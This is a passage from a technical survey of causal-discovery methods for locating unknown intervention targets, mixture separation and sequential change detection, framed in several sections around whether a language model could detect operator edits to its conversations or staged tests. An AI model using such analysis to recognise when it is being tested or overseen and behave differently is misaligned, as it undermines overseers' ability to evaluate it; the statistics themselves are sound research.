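In their main simulations, Turkoglu and colleagues intervened on each of ten variables in a separate batch of 1,000 samples. They measured target recovery by the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.1 for random guessing. SCOUT scored between 0.98 and 1.00 when the intervention shifted the mean of the target's noise or rescaled the noise. With 70 variables, SCOUT still scored 1.00 for shifts, while BACKSHIFT, an older method for linear systems, scored 0.03 or less.

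The scores were much lower when the intervention reversed the sign of the target's mechanism and left its noise alone. They were 0.26 with normal noise and about 0.6 with two other noise distributions. Turkoglu and colleagues explain that these interventions change the data's distribution less. A carefully fitted text edit is probably more like this harder case than like a shift in a mean.

SCOUT's success also depends on the network that reshapes the noise. Without it, the score for mean shifts fell from 1.00 to 0.14, even in the test where the noise was already normal.

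### An exact search

Xu, Taeb and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets*, avoid local optima by solving the optimisation exactly, but under narrower assumptions. Their method, PS-MIP, covers hard interventions in linear systems with normal noise. For each variable, it considers the candidate parent sets and every possible list of batches in which the variable was a target. It fits one shared regression to the batches where the variable was not a target, and a separate variance to each of the others. Each fit has a simple formula, so the method can score every combination in advance and store the best target list for each parent set. A solver then picks one parent set per variable to minimise the total score without forming a cycle, and the lists stored for those parent sets give the estimated targets.

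The running example shows the trade-off. Suppose the ordinary and crude batches are equally large and $X_1$ is the candidate parent of $X_2$. If $X_2$ is not a target, one regression must cover both batches. Its leftover variance is 1.25, which gives a score of $1 + \ln 1.25 \approx 1.22$. If $X_2$ is a target in the crude batch, both leftover variances are 1 and the score is 1 plus the penalty for adding a target. PS-MIP picks the lower score, so it labels $X_2$ a target whenever the penalty is below about 0.22. In the paper's simulations, the penalty was below 0.01.

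Those simulations had 10, 20 or 30 variables, 1,000 ordinary samples and five altered batches of 200 samples each. Up to half the variables could be targets in a batch. On denser graphs, PS-MIP raised fewer false alarms than UT-IGSP while finding a similar share of the true targets. The two methods performed more similarly on sparser graphs. DCDI produced no usable accuracy scores within its limit of one hour per setting.

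Exact optimization takes a lot of computing time. PS-MIP's solver proved its solution optimal in 126 of 180 fits. On dense graphs with 20 or 30 variables, the typical fit took over an hour, compared with under a second for UT-IGSP.

### Finding targets without the whole graph

An analyst who only wants the targets can skip most of the graph. Varıcı, Shanmugam and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Intervention Target Estimation in Linear Models*, did this for linear systems with CITE (Causal Intervention Target Estimator). It works with the inverse of the covariance matrix. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the noise in $X_i$ and $B_{ij}$ is the strength of the arrow from $X_i$ to $X_j$, the diagonal entry for $X_i$ is

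$$\Theta_{ii} = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2} + \sum_{j \in \text{children of } i} \frac{B_{ij}^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

This entry involves only the variable's own noise and its links to its children, so it can change only if $X_i$ or one of its children is a target. CITE first estimates the difference between the two batches' inverse matrices and discards every variable whose diagonal entry stayed the same. Among the rest, it rules out the variables that look unchanged when examined alone. It then groups the remaining candidates by which of these ruled-out variables they share ancestors with, and repeats the comparison on subsets within each group. A candidate that looks unchanged in some subset is not a target.

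These are the diagonal entries in the running example, with an extra column for an operator who draws $X_2$ from $N(0,4)$:

| Entry | Ordinary | $X_2$ from $N(0,4)$ | Crude, $N(0,1)$ | Matched, $N(0,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 2 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.5 |
| $X_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $N(0,4)$, CITE immediately rules out $X_3$, then rules out $X_1$ because $X_1$ taken alone still has variance 1, and correctly identifies $X_2$ as the target. It misses both of the original replacements. The crude one leaves the entry for $X_2$ at 2 because the noise variance is 1 before and after. CITE defines a target as a variable whose noise variance changed, so its model doesn't cover this intervention. The matched replacement does change the entry, but $X_2$ taken alone has variance 2 in both batches, so CITE rules it out.

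CITE's main advantage is speed. In simulations with 100 variables, 5,000 samples and shifted means, it took 0.3 seconds, compared with 61 for UT-IGSP. The two had similar accuracy, with CITE reaching a precision of 0.94 (the share of named variables that were real targets) and a recall of 0.98 (the share of real targets that it named), and UT-IGSP reaching 0.93 and 1.00. The number of comparisons CITE makes can still grow exponentially if many suspected targets fall into the same group.

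LIT (Locating Intervention Targets), a method by Yang and colleagues, allows hidden common causes, unlike CITE and the methods above. It first trains a network to predict which batch each data point came from. Under the paper's conditions, this recovers the noise terms whose distributions vary between batches, but does not identify which variable each one belongs to. There must be more batches than targets.

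LIT then matches noises to variables. Suppose an intervention on the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$ changes only the noise of $X_2$, and LIT has recovered that noise. $X_1$ is independent of the noise, so $X_1$ is not a target. $X_2$ and $X_3$ both depend on the noise, but $X_3$ is independent of it given $X_1$ and $X_2$, so the noise must enter at $X_2$. Without hidden causes, the number of these independence tests grows only with the square of the number of variables when the number of targets is fixed.

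Unlike earlier methods, LIT also allows hidden causes to be targets. It can't always determine whether the experimenter altered a recorded variable or a hidden cause of it. When it can't, it lists the recorded variable as a candidate target.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data from 8, 16 or 32 batches. On linear data without hidden causes, CITE was among the best and LIT did reasonably well. Both were accurate on nonlinear data. With hidden causes, CITE and UT-IGSP did much worse and LIT did best.

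### Training on simulated versions of the data

TICL, the method in *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024), trains a new model for every data set. It pools the batches and adds a column for each intervention, as in Joint Causal Inference. Starting from another algorithm's estimate, it samples several hundred graphs that could plausibly have produced the data and generates an artificial data set from each. These data sets can serve as training examples because the graph behind each one is known. TICL trains one classifier to recognise links and another to recognise v-structures, then applies both to the original data. The links from the intervention columns give the targets.

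The tests used 14 published networks of discrete variables, ranging from a few variables to over 100, with 10,000 samples and soft interventions on one variable at a time. Chen and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. Four of the networks show the range:

| Network | UT-IGSP | CITE | TICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
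| Sachs | 0.33 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Alarm | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Pathfinder | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

TICL scored best or tied for best on all 14 networks, though its lowest score was only 0.50. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CITE, which assumes linear relationships. UT-IGSP scored above 0.9 on precision and recall in Varıcı and colleagues' simulations but only 0.04 on Pathfinder, so a score from one benchmark is a poor guide to performance on another kind of data.

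### Tests on real measurements

Xu and colleagues tested PS-MIP on a light tunnel, a physical apparatus with a coloured light source and sensors. The ten variables were the brightness of the red, green and blue light, one electrical current and six light readings. In ordinary operation, a program made the brightness of green depend on red, and that of blue depend on green, like the chain in the running example. In each of three altered batches, the program set one colour independently of its usual input. The ordinary batch and the three altered batches each had 10,000 measurements.

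The researchers told the algorithms which batch was ordinary but not which colour the program had altered. PS-MIP found all 23 links in the reference graph, plus four false ones at its best setting. UT-IGSP had at least seven false links. An older method that received the true targets did no better than PS-MIP, so hiding the targets did not visibly worsen the results in this experiment. However, the solver hit its time limit in all 17 PS-MIP runs, so it did not prove that any of these solutions was the best possible.

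Biological data are messier. Squires and colleagues tested UT-IGSP on protein measurements from human immune cells, 1,755 observational and 4,091 interventional. It recovered the known network about as well without information about the targets as with it. Varıcı and colleagues applied CITE to 24 genes in immune cells, using experiments that each deleted one gene, and it recovered the directions of links more accurately than UT-IGSP. Turkoglu and colleagues applied SCOUT to 61 genes in melanoma cells, for which no reference graph exists, and found that it predicted held-out data better than its competitors. In a realistic simulation of ten genes, where they could check the targets, SCOUT scored 0.98 at identifying them and BACKSHIFT scored 0.43.

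The real-data results are encouraging but indirect, because they measure the quality of graphs or predictions rather than the accuracy of the estimated targets. A good graph suggests that the estimated targets were reasonable but does not show how many were correct.

### What each method assumes

| Method | Regime labels | Hidden common causes | Feedback loops | Relationships | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
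| UT-IGSP | Batches known, ordinary one identified | No | No | Any, with a suitable statistical test | Hard or soft |
| DCDI | Batches known, ordinary one identified | No | No | Any that the networks can fit | Hard or soft |
| SCOUT | Batches known | No | Yes | Nonlinear, but must bring inputs closer together | Soft |
| PS-MIP | Batches known, ordinary one identified | No | No | Linear, normal noise | Hard |
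| CITE | Two known batches at a time | No | No | Linear | Must change the target's noise |
| LIT | Batches known, more of them than targets | Yes, but may name extra variables | No | Linear or nonlinear | Soft, changing only the noise |
| TICL | Batches known, ordinary one identified | No | No | Discrete variables | Hard or soft |

### Which assumptions a trained system could meet

A language model monitoring its own inputs would easily satisfy some of these assumptions. Text has no feedback loops, because each token can depend only on earlier ones. This order is known, so the model does not have to search over orderings as UT-IGSP does. It also does not need the mechanisms to be linear. DCDI has to train networks to learn the ordinary mechanisms, but a language model can use its own next-token predictions as a reference, as long as the conversation resembles the training data.

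DCDI, SCOUT and PS-MIP penalise extra targets, so they favour explanations with few altered variables. This suits a single edited sentence but not a staged test.

The missing regime labels are a more serious obstacle. Every method above requires knowing which data points belong together, and LIT's first step is to learn to predict the label. The date or the format of a prompt might serve as a rough substitute, but both can change for reasons unrelated to oversight. Training data could replace the ordinary batch, but only if the developers did not intervene there too, and the model can't verify this from the text alone. The next section covers methods that work without labels.

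The model also could not rule out hidden common causes, such as a user's unstated circumstances. LIT can handle hidden causes, but it requires more batches than targets, which is hard to check when the number of targets is unknown. It is just as hard to confirm faithfulness, which a matched replacement violates.

The model would also have to assume what kind of intervention to look for, and a wrong assumption can lead to errors. Xu and colleagues' simulations included GnIES, a method that assumes an intervention changes a target's noise but preserves the influence of its parents. The simulated interventions removed that influence, and GnIES found fewer of the true links and more false ones than PS-MIP.

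## Finding the intervened data when none are labelled

A deployed system receives ordinary and altered episodes in one stream, with nothing to mark which are which. Statisticians call such data a mixture. If $P_0$ is the ordinary distribution and $P_1, \ldots, P_m$ are the distributions under $m$ different interventions, the analyst sees only samples from

$$P_{\text{mix}}(x) = \pi_0 P_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \pi_k P_k(x)$$

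Each weight $\pi_k$ is the share of episodes from regime $k$, and the weights sum to 1. The analyst has to recover the weights and the target of each intervention. Even a perfect answer would give only the probability that episode $x$ came from regime $k$, which is $\pi_k P_k(x) / P_{\text{mix}}(x)$, and not a label for each episode.

### One variable, many explanations

Kumar and Sinha (2022), in *Disentangling Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions*, show that a single yes-or-no variable is enough to make this impossible. Suppose the variable equals 1 in half of all ordinary episodes, and the analyst knows this. In some episodes an operator forces it to 0 or to 1. The mixed data contain 60% ones. All of these explanations fit:

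| Ordinary episodes | Forced to 0 | Forced to 1 | Resulting share of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 40% + 20% = 60% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% + 40% = 60% |
| 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% + 60% = 60% |

More data would not help. The analyst can conclude only that the operator altered at least a fifth of the episodes, and possibly all of them. If the operator had forced zeros and ones equally often, the data would contain 50% ones and the analyst could not even detect the interventions.

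Kumar and Sinha restore uniqueness with two assumptions, positivity and exclusion. Positivity means every combination of values has some chance of occurring in ordinary data. Without it, a variable might always be 0, so forcing it to 0 would change nothing and any weight for that intervention would fit. Exclusion means each variable has at least one value that no intervention forces on it. In the table, only the top row satisfies exclusion.

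Under these assumptions, an analyst who already knows the ordinary causal model can recover every target and weight from the mixture, even if some interventions hit several variables at once. The proof also gives an algorithm that sets aside the last variable in causal order, solves the smaller problem, and then works out how often each intervention it has found also forced the last variable. To tell the interventions apart, the algorithm uses episodes where the other variables have values that no intervention forces, since an intervention on those variables could not have produced such episodes.

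Kumar and Sinha consider the exclusion assumption mild, because interventions are unlikely to force every value of a variable that has many. That is plausible for an operator who inserts a few stock sentences. But the assumption fails for an operator who uses matched replacements, which are drawn at random from everything the model might have written, because a random draw is equivalent to a mixture of forced values that includes every possible value.

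The algorithm also needs a lot of data. In simulations with about a million samples, the share of true targets it found fell quickly as the networks grew from 4 variables to 32.

### Separating normal distributions

Kumar, Shiragur and Uhler (2024), in *Learning Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions*, assume that the system is linear with normal noise and that each intervention has one target, but they do not require the analyst to know the causal model. Under these assumptions, the data are a mixture of normal distributions, which has a shape that no single normal distribution can have.

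For example, suppose the operator makes the matched replacement from the running example in half of the episodes. $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each have exactly the same distribution as before, so none of them looks unusual alone. But the difference $X_2 - X_1$ has variance 1 in ordinary episodes and 3 in altered ones. Over all episodes, its variance is 2 and the average of its fourth power is 15. That average would be 12 for a single normal distribution with variance 2. The excess is evidence of two regimes, even without labels.

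Kumar and colleagues prove that an analyst can recover the weight, mean and covariance of every component if each intervention changes the strength of an arrow into its target, or the mean or variance of the target's noise. For a fixed number of components, the required sample size grows polynomially with the number of variables. It also grows as the smallest change made by any intervention shrinks, and as the rarest component becomes rarer.

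The method, Mixture-UTIGSP, has two stages. The first fits normal mixtures with progressively fewer components and stops when removing another would make the fit noticeably worse. The second passes the estimated components to UT-IGSP, the ordering search described in the previous section, which identifies the targets. UT-IGSP also needs a separate sample of ordinary data, because separating the components does not reveal which one is ordinary. With the matched replacement, the first stage can succeed while the second still fails, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ remain equally good candidates.

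The simulations used 4, 6 or 8 variables and between 1,024 and 131,072 samples. With up to about 16,000 samples, UT-IGSP identified the targets much more accurately when given correctly separated data. With more samples, most of this advantage disappeared.

The results on real data were poor. Kumar and colleagues pooled the immune-cell protein measurements that Squires and colleagues had analysed in batches. The pooled data had six components, but the method found four, two or one, depending on the threshold for counting them. The overlap between the targets it named and the true targets averaged 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect. UT-IGSP scored only 0.05 even with correctly separated data, so mixing was not the main obstacle. Given that low score, Squires and colleagues' comparison of runs with and without target information is little evidence that the algorithm had identified the targets.

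### Pooled data and invariant features

This approach depends heavily on the assumption that the noise is normal. If the noise could have any shape, a single heavy-tailed distribution would explain the excess in $X_2 - X_1$ just as well as two regimes. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) notes that mixtures are generally unidentifiable when their components can take any form.

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves a related impossibility result in machine learning. Researchers in that field often want a model to rely on invariant features, whose relationship to the outcome is the same in every environment (their word for a regime). Most methods for this need to know which environment each data point came from.

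In Lin and colleagues' example, the outcome $Y$ and two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are all binary. In the pooled data, $X_1$ agrees with $Y$ 75% of the time and $X_2$ agrees with $Y$ 85% of the time. Two equally common environments could have produced these data in either of two ways:

| | Invariant relationship | Changing relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | $X_1$ causes $Y$, with 75% agreement | $Y$ causes $X_2$, with 80% agreement in one environment and 90% in the other |
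| Explanation B | $X_2$ causes $Y$, with 85% agreement | $Y$ causes $X_1$, with 80% agreement in one environment and 70% in the other |

The two explanations give the same pooled distribution but differ in which variable's mechanism changed. A single environment with constant agreement rates of 75% and 85% would also fit, so the analyst cannot tell whether anything changed. With environment labels, the analyst would only have to check which agreement rate differed between environments. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such pooled distribution, a different process with different invariant features could have generated the same data.

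They confirmed this with coloured images of handwritten digits. In one data set the digit's shape was the invariant feature and its colour was unreliable, and in the other the roles were reversed. EIIL, a method that infers the environments from the data, reached 67.2% accuracy under new conditions on the first data set but only 17.8% on the second. A method that received the true environment labels scored 66.4% and 84.7%. EIIL relied on shape both times, so it succeeded on the first data set because its built-in bias toward shape happened to be correct there.

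Extra information about each data point, such as when or where someone collected it, can replace the labels if it meets two conditions. It must not help predict the outcome once the invariant features are known, and the analyst must be able to use it to split the data into groups that reveal the instability of every unreliable feature. In one simulation, a feature became less reliable halfway through the record. The ZIN method, given only the time of each data point, averaged 87.50% accuracy in new environments, compared with 87.57% for the method with true labels and 75.37% for ordinary training.

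### What order in time adds

Time helps most when interventions come in runs, because neighbouring data points then probably share a regime. Suppose an operator switches between two coins, and an analyst wants to infer each coin's bias and how often the operator uses each coin. Single tosses reveal only the overall rate of heads. If the tosses come in pairs from the same coin, the analyst also learns how often both land heads. Groups of three add how often all three land heads, which is enough to solve for the three unknowns.

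*On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) proves that the distributions of $m$ regimes, whatever their shape, can always be identified from groups of $2m-1$ independent observations, where each group comes from a single regime. Groups of $2m-2$ are sometimes too small. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) shows that smaller groups can be enough when the regimes are more distinct. For example, five regimes require groups of nine in the worst case, but groups of three are enough if no regime's distribution is a linear combination of the others.

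The analyst may not know where one run ends and the next begins. A hidden Markov model handles this by letting each data point's regime depend on the previous one. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that such a model is identifiable whatever the shape of the regimes' distributions, provided that the distributions are linearly independent and the matrix of switching probabilities has full rank. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) shows that the distributions only have to differ, but that the rank condition is necessary. With two regimes, full rank means that the chance of an episode being altered depends on whether the previous one was. If the operator tosses a coin before each episode to decide whether to alter it, this condition fails, and the order of the episodes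 carries no information about the regimes.

### Segmenting a record into regimes

Zan, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series*, built a method called RCBNB-MB that divides a record into regimes and learns a causal graph for each. The analyst specifies the number of regimes. The method starts from a random assignment of time points to regimes and then alternates between two steps:

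1. It learns a causal graph for each regime from the points currently assigned to it. It then trains a predictor for each variable, using the variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents. Together these form the variable's Markov blanket, which contains all the information in the graph that is useful for predicting it.
2. It reassigns each time point to the regime whose predictors make the smallest total squared error there. Limits on the minimum size of a regime and on the number of switches prevent the record from breaking into fragments.

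The method repeats this from many random starts and keeps the best result. If the chain in the running example were a time series, $X_1$ would help to predict $X_2$ in ordinary stretches but not in those where the operator replaced $X_2$. This difference in prediction error separates the two regimes.

In simulations with six variables and 600 time points, RCBNB-MB misassigned 1.27% of the points with two regimes and 0.81% with three. CASTOR, an earlier method, misassigned 20% and 14%. The test was fairly easy, because each regime was one unbroken stretch. Zan and colleagues cannot guarantee that RCBNB-MB converges to the right answer, and points near a boundary between regimes are hard to assign.

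They also tried the method on 2,100 minutes of data from a computer-monitoring system, in which an expert had identified a 100-minute anomaly. When set to find two regimes, the method located the normal and abnormal periods with only small errors. When set to find three, it added a regime at the boundary, possibly a transition. The number of regimes the analyst chooses can therefore produce one that the expert did not identify.

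*SpaceTime* (Mameche, Cornanguer and colleagues, 2025) identifies which mechanism changed as well as when. The method splits the data at points where prediction errors jump, then tests each variable's mechanism for differences between the segments. In ten years of measurements from a German forest, it marked 2003, a drought year, as a separate regime. It assumes that every regime lasts for a minimum time, 30 steps in the experiments. It also assumes that each variable keeps the same causal parents, so it suits soft interventions better than hard ones.

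### Single altered episodes

Segmentation is of little use for finding an isolated edit. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) instead treats every data point as a possible intervention of its own. It distinguishes mechanistic anomalies, where something changes the variable itself, from measurement anomalies, where the variable behaves normally but its recorded value is wrong.

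In one episode of the running example, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 0, 6 and 6. $X_2$ is far from the value expected given $X_1$, but $X_3$ follows $X_2$ as usual, so something probably changed $X_2$ itself. In another episode the values are 0, 6 and 0, so $X_2$ does not fit $X_1$, and $X_3$ does not fit $X_2$. Two mechanisms could have failed together, but a single false record of $X_2$ explains both mismatches. Suhr and colleagues' model favours the explanation with fewer failures unless the evidence against it is strong. The first episode is like editing a conversation before it continues, and the second is like changing the transcript afterwards.

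This approach relies on a good model of ordinary data and assumes that well over half of the data points are unaltered. The analyst must also decide in advance what distribution the replaced values follow. Even then, some errors are unavoidable, because the method can mistake an extreme but genuine episode for an altered one or miss a matched replacement that happens to suit the request.

A learning system cannot tell from the data whether a variable's mechanism changed or its value was recorded falsely if the variable does not affect any others and both kinds of anomaly draw replacement values from the same distribution. The latest message in a conversation is such a variable until someone replies to it.

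## How much evidence it takes to tell whether, when and where

A learner can know both regimes exactly and still misjudge an episode, because the same request and reply could have come from either. How often it must go wrong depends on the total variation distance between the regimes, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

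The total variation distance (TV) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same data. A test can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a real intervention. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) states the standard bound that, for any test, the larger of these two error rates is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) explains that every test must sometimes err unless the two distributions have essentially no outcomes in common.

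If altered and ordinary episodes are equally common, the best possible average error is exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$. For a single episode of the running example, in which an operator replaces the middle variable of a chain, this gives:

| What the learner sees | Crude replacement | Matched replacement |
|---|---|---|
| $X_2$ alone | TV 0.17, at best 58% correct | TV 0, at best 50% correct |
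| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | TV 0.30, at best 65% correct | TV 0.31, at best 65% correct |

Seeing $X_3$ as well as $X_2$ would not help, because the mechanism of $X_3$ is the same in every regime.

The 50% in the table is chance accuracy, and more data cannot improve it. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) proves this for a related problem, where a tester must decide from a deployed model's answers whether someone has tampered with the model. With $N$ samples, the tester's advantage (how much more often it answers "tampered" when that is true than when it is false) is at most $N$ times the total variation distance, so if the distance is zero, the advantage is zero for every $N$. The proof covers any function of the data, so it applies to a very capable language model as well as to a simple rule.

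The figures of 58% and 65% also assume that the operator alters half the episodes. Suppose instead that the operator makes the crude replacement in 1% of them, and the learner sees a request of $X_1 = 2$ followed by a reply of $X_2 = 0$. This pair is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely under the replacement as in an ordinary episode, but the probability that the operator altered this episode is still only about 7%.

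### From one episode to many

Evidence adds up over episodes, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how fast. If $f_0$ is the ordinary distribution and $f_1$ the new one, the divergence of the new regime from the old is

$$D(f_1 \| f_0) = \int f_1(x) \ln \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\, dx$$

This is the average log-likelihood ratio of an altered episode, measured in nats. Each nat multiplies the odds in favour of an intervention by $e$, or about 2.7. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

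For two normal distributions it has a simple form:

$$D\big(N(m_1, v_1) \,\|\, N(m_0, v_0)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{v_1 + (m_1 - m_0)^2}{v_0} - 1 - \ln\frac{v_1}{v_0}\right]$$

In the running example, the operator draws $X_2$ from $N(0, v)$ instead of the ordinary $N(x_1, 1)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the first distribution from the second, averaged over $X_1$ (which has variance 1), is $\tfrac{1}{2}(v - \ln v)$. This is 0.5 nats for the crude replacement ($v = 1$) and 0.653 nats for the matched one ($v = 2$). A learner that sees only $X_2$ has to compare $N(0, v)$ with $N(0, 2)$, the ordinary marginal distribution of $X_2$, so the divergence is 0.097 nats for the crude replacement and zero for the matched one.

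These numbers give a minimum batch size. Suppose a learner receives a batch of $n$ episodes, either all ordinary or all altered. An inequality in *Minimax optimal testing by classification* implies that the larger of its two error rates is at least $\tfrac{1}{4}e^{-nD}$. If the alteration is the crude replacement, the learner therefore needs at least 7 episodes to get both error rates down to 1% when it sees the request and the reply, and at least 34 when it sees only the reply.

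### Detecting the start of a run

More realistically, episodes arrive one at a time. They are ordinary at first, and from some unknown point onward the operator replaces every reply. The learner should raise an alarm soon after the change, but seldom before it. Statisticians call this sequential change detection, and the standard procedure is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which dates from 1954:

1. For each new episode, compute the log-likelihood ratio $\ell = \ln\big(f_1(x)/f_0(x)\big)$.
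2. Add it to a running total $W$, and reset the total to zero whenever it would become negative.
3. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

In ordinary episodes $\ell$ is negative on average, so the total stays near zero. After the change it climbs by $D$ nats per episode on average. For the crude replacement, $\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1^2 - x_1 x_2$. Here is a short invented record with a threshold of 6.9:

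| Episode | Regime | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $\ell$ | Total $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 1 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Ordinary | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 1.5 | 2 | −1.9 | 0 |
| 4 | Altered | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | Altered | 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| 6 | Altered | −2 | 1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 7 | Altered | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 7.1 (alarm) |

The alarm comes after four altered episodes, which is lucky, since the average gain is only half a nat.

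A lower threshold detects a change sooner but raises more false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate this with normally distributed data whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a change too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it would have detected the change sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

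Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out how good this trade-off can be. Let $g$ be the average time between false alarms. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, restate Lorden's theorem: among all procedures with at least $g$ episodes between false alarms on average, the smallest achievable delay is

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln g}{D(f_1 \| f_0)}$$

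The delay here is an average over the data after the change, for the worst-case starting point and the worst-case data before it. CUSUM with a threshold of $\ln g$ achieves this delay. In Lorden's argument, CUSUM is a series of tests, with a new one starting at every episode. If each test has a probability of at most $1/g$ of ever raising a false alarm, the first false alarm from any of them takes at least $g$ episodes on average. After a change, each episode adds about $D$ nats of evidence, and a test needs $\ln g$ nats to raise an alarm.

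With one false alarm per 1,000 episodes, $\ln g$ is 6.9. These are the delays for the running example, with a stricter setting for comparison:

| What the learner sees | Replacement | Nats per episode | Delay, $g$ = 1,000 | Delay, $g$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Matched | 0.653 | 11 episodes | 21 episodes |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Crude | 0.5 | 14 episodes | 28 episodes |
| $X_2$ alone | Crude | 0.097 | 72 episodes | 143 episodes |
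| $X_2$ alone | Matched | 0 | Never | Never |

The matched replacement is harder to detect from replies alone, but easier once the learner can compare replies with requests, because its replies vary more and so conflict with the requests more strongly. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the detection delay.

Lorden's theorem is asymptotic. The ratio between the formula and the true minimum delay approaches 1 as $g$ grows, so the figures for $g$ = 1,000 could be off by several episodes. But the formula does not depend much on Lorden's pessimistic definition of delay. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same lower bound for a milder definition, which averages over the data before the change.

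A learner can run CUSUM across episodes only if it carries the total from one episode to the next. A language model that starts every conversation afresh can't do this, so the single-episode limits apply, but it can still accumulate evidence over tokens within a conversation. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's bound to the tokens of a language model's output, with the start of a hallucination as the change to detect. From a 33-dimensional signal for each token, the paper estimates a divergence of about 3.5 nats, which gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens with one false alarm per 100 tokens. The estimate concerns hallucinations rather than oversight interventions and relies on a simple normal-distribution model of the signal, but it shows how quickly evidence can build up when each observation is highly informative.

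Lorden's theorem also assumes independent observations, but tokens depend on one another. According to Xie and colleagues, the result still holds under some regularity conditions if each log-likelihood ratio is conditional on all earlier tokens and the long-run average of those ratios replaces $D$. Each ratio compares a token's probability with and without an intervention. A language model's next-token predictions provide the probability without one, but to estimate the probability with one, the model would need some idea of how an operator writes.

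### When the run began, and what changed

An alarm shows that a change has happened, and the last time the total was zero gives an estimate of when. In the invented record, the total was last zero after episode 3, so the estimated start is episode 4, which is correct.

This estimate doesn't become exact with more data. The hypotheses that the run began at episode 4 and that it began at episode 5 differ only in whether episode 4 was altered, so every other episode has the same likelihood under both. If episode 4 looks ambiguous, observing more altered episodes will not settle the question.

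Finding the target can take comparatively few extra episodes. If the learner knows the order of the variables and there are no hidden common causes, it can run a separate CUSUM for each mechanism and see which one raises the alarm. The divergence is a sum of one term per mechanism, and in the running example only the term for $X_2$ given $X_1$ is above zero. Watching three mechanisms gives three chances of a false alarm, so each CUSUM needs a threshold of about $\ln 3g$ to keep the overall rate the same. With $g$ = 1,000, the delay for the crude replacement rises from 14 episodes to 16. With a thousand candidate positions, it rises to 28. If the learner doesn't know the order, the target of the matched replacement stays ambiguous however long it waits.

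### Rare, scattered interventions

The delays of 11 or 14 episodes hold if the operator alters every episode once the run begins. If the operator alters only a random tenth of them, a learner that sees only the replies needs about 8,800 episodes to detect the crude replacement, instead of 72. Reducing the altered share by a factor of 10 reduces the divergence by a factor of more than 100.

Rare interventions are hard to detect, whatever method the operator uses. If the operator alters one episode in 10,000, the mixed data are within a total variation distance of 0.0001 of ordinary data. The bound in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* then limits any learner's advantage to 10 percentage points after 1,000 episodes.

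Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied how rare and how weak such effects can be before they disappear. Their model has $n$ items, each with a score. Ordinary scores follow $N(0, 1)$. A small share $\varepsilon$ of the items are altered, and their scores follow $N(\mu, 1)$. For a learning system, a score might measure how badly a reply fits its request. Two exponents describe the problem, $\beta$ for rarity and $r$ for strength:

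$$\varepsilon = n^{-\beta}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{2 r \ln n}$$

For $\beta$ between ½ and 1, there is a sharp boundary:

$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta \le \tfrac{3}{4} \\ \left(1 - \sqrt{1 - \beta}\right)^2 & \text{if } \tfrac{3}{4} < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

As $n$ grows, the best test's errors vanish if $r$ is above $\rho^*(\beta)$, and every test becomes useless if $r$ is below it. This boundary applies only to detecting whether any items are altered. Donoho and Jin also identify a smaller region in which a learner can estimate the individual shifts.

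The boundary for picking out individual items follows from counting. If the cut-off is $\sqrt{2 q \ln n}$, roughly $n^{1-q}$ ordinary items exceed it by chance, and there are $n^{1-\beta}$ altered items in total. Keeping the false finds well below the true ones requires $q > \beta$, and getting most of the altered items above the cut-off requires $r > q$. Both are possible only if $r > \beta$.

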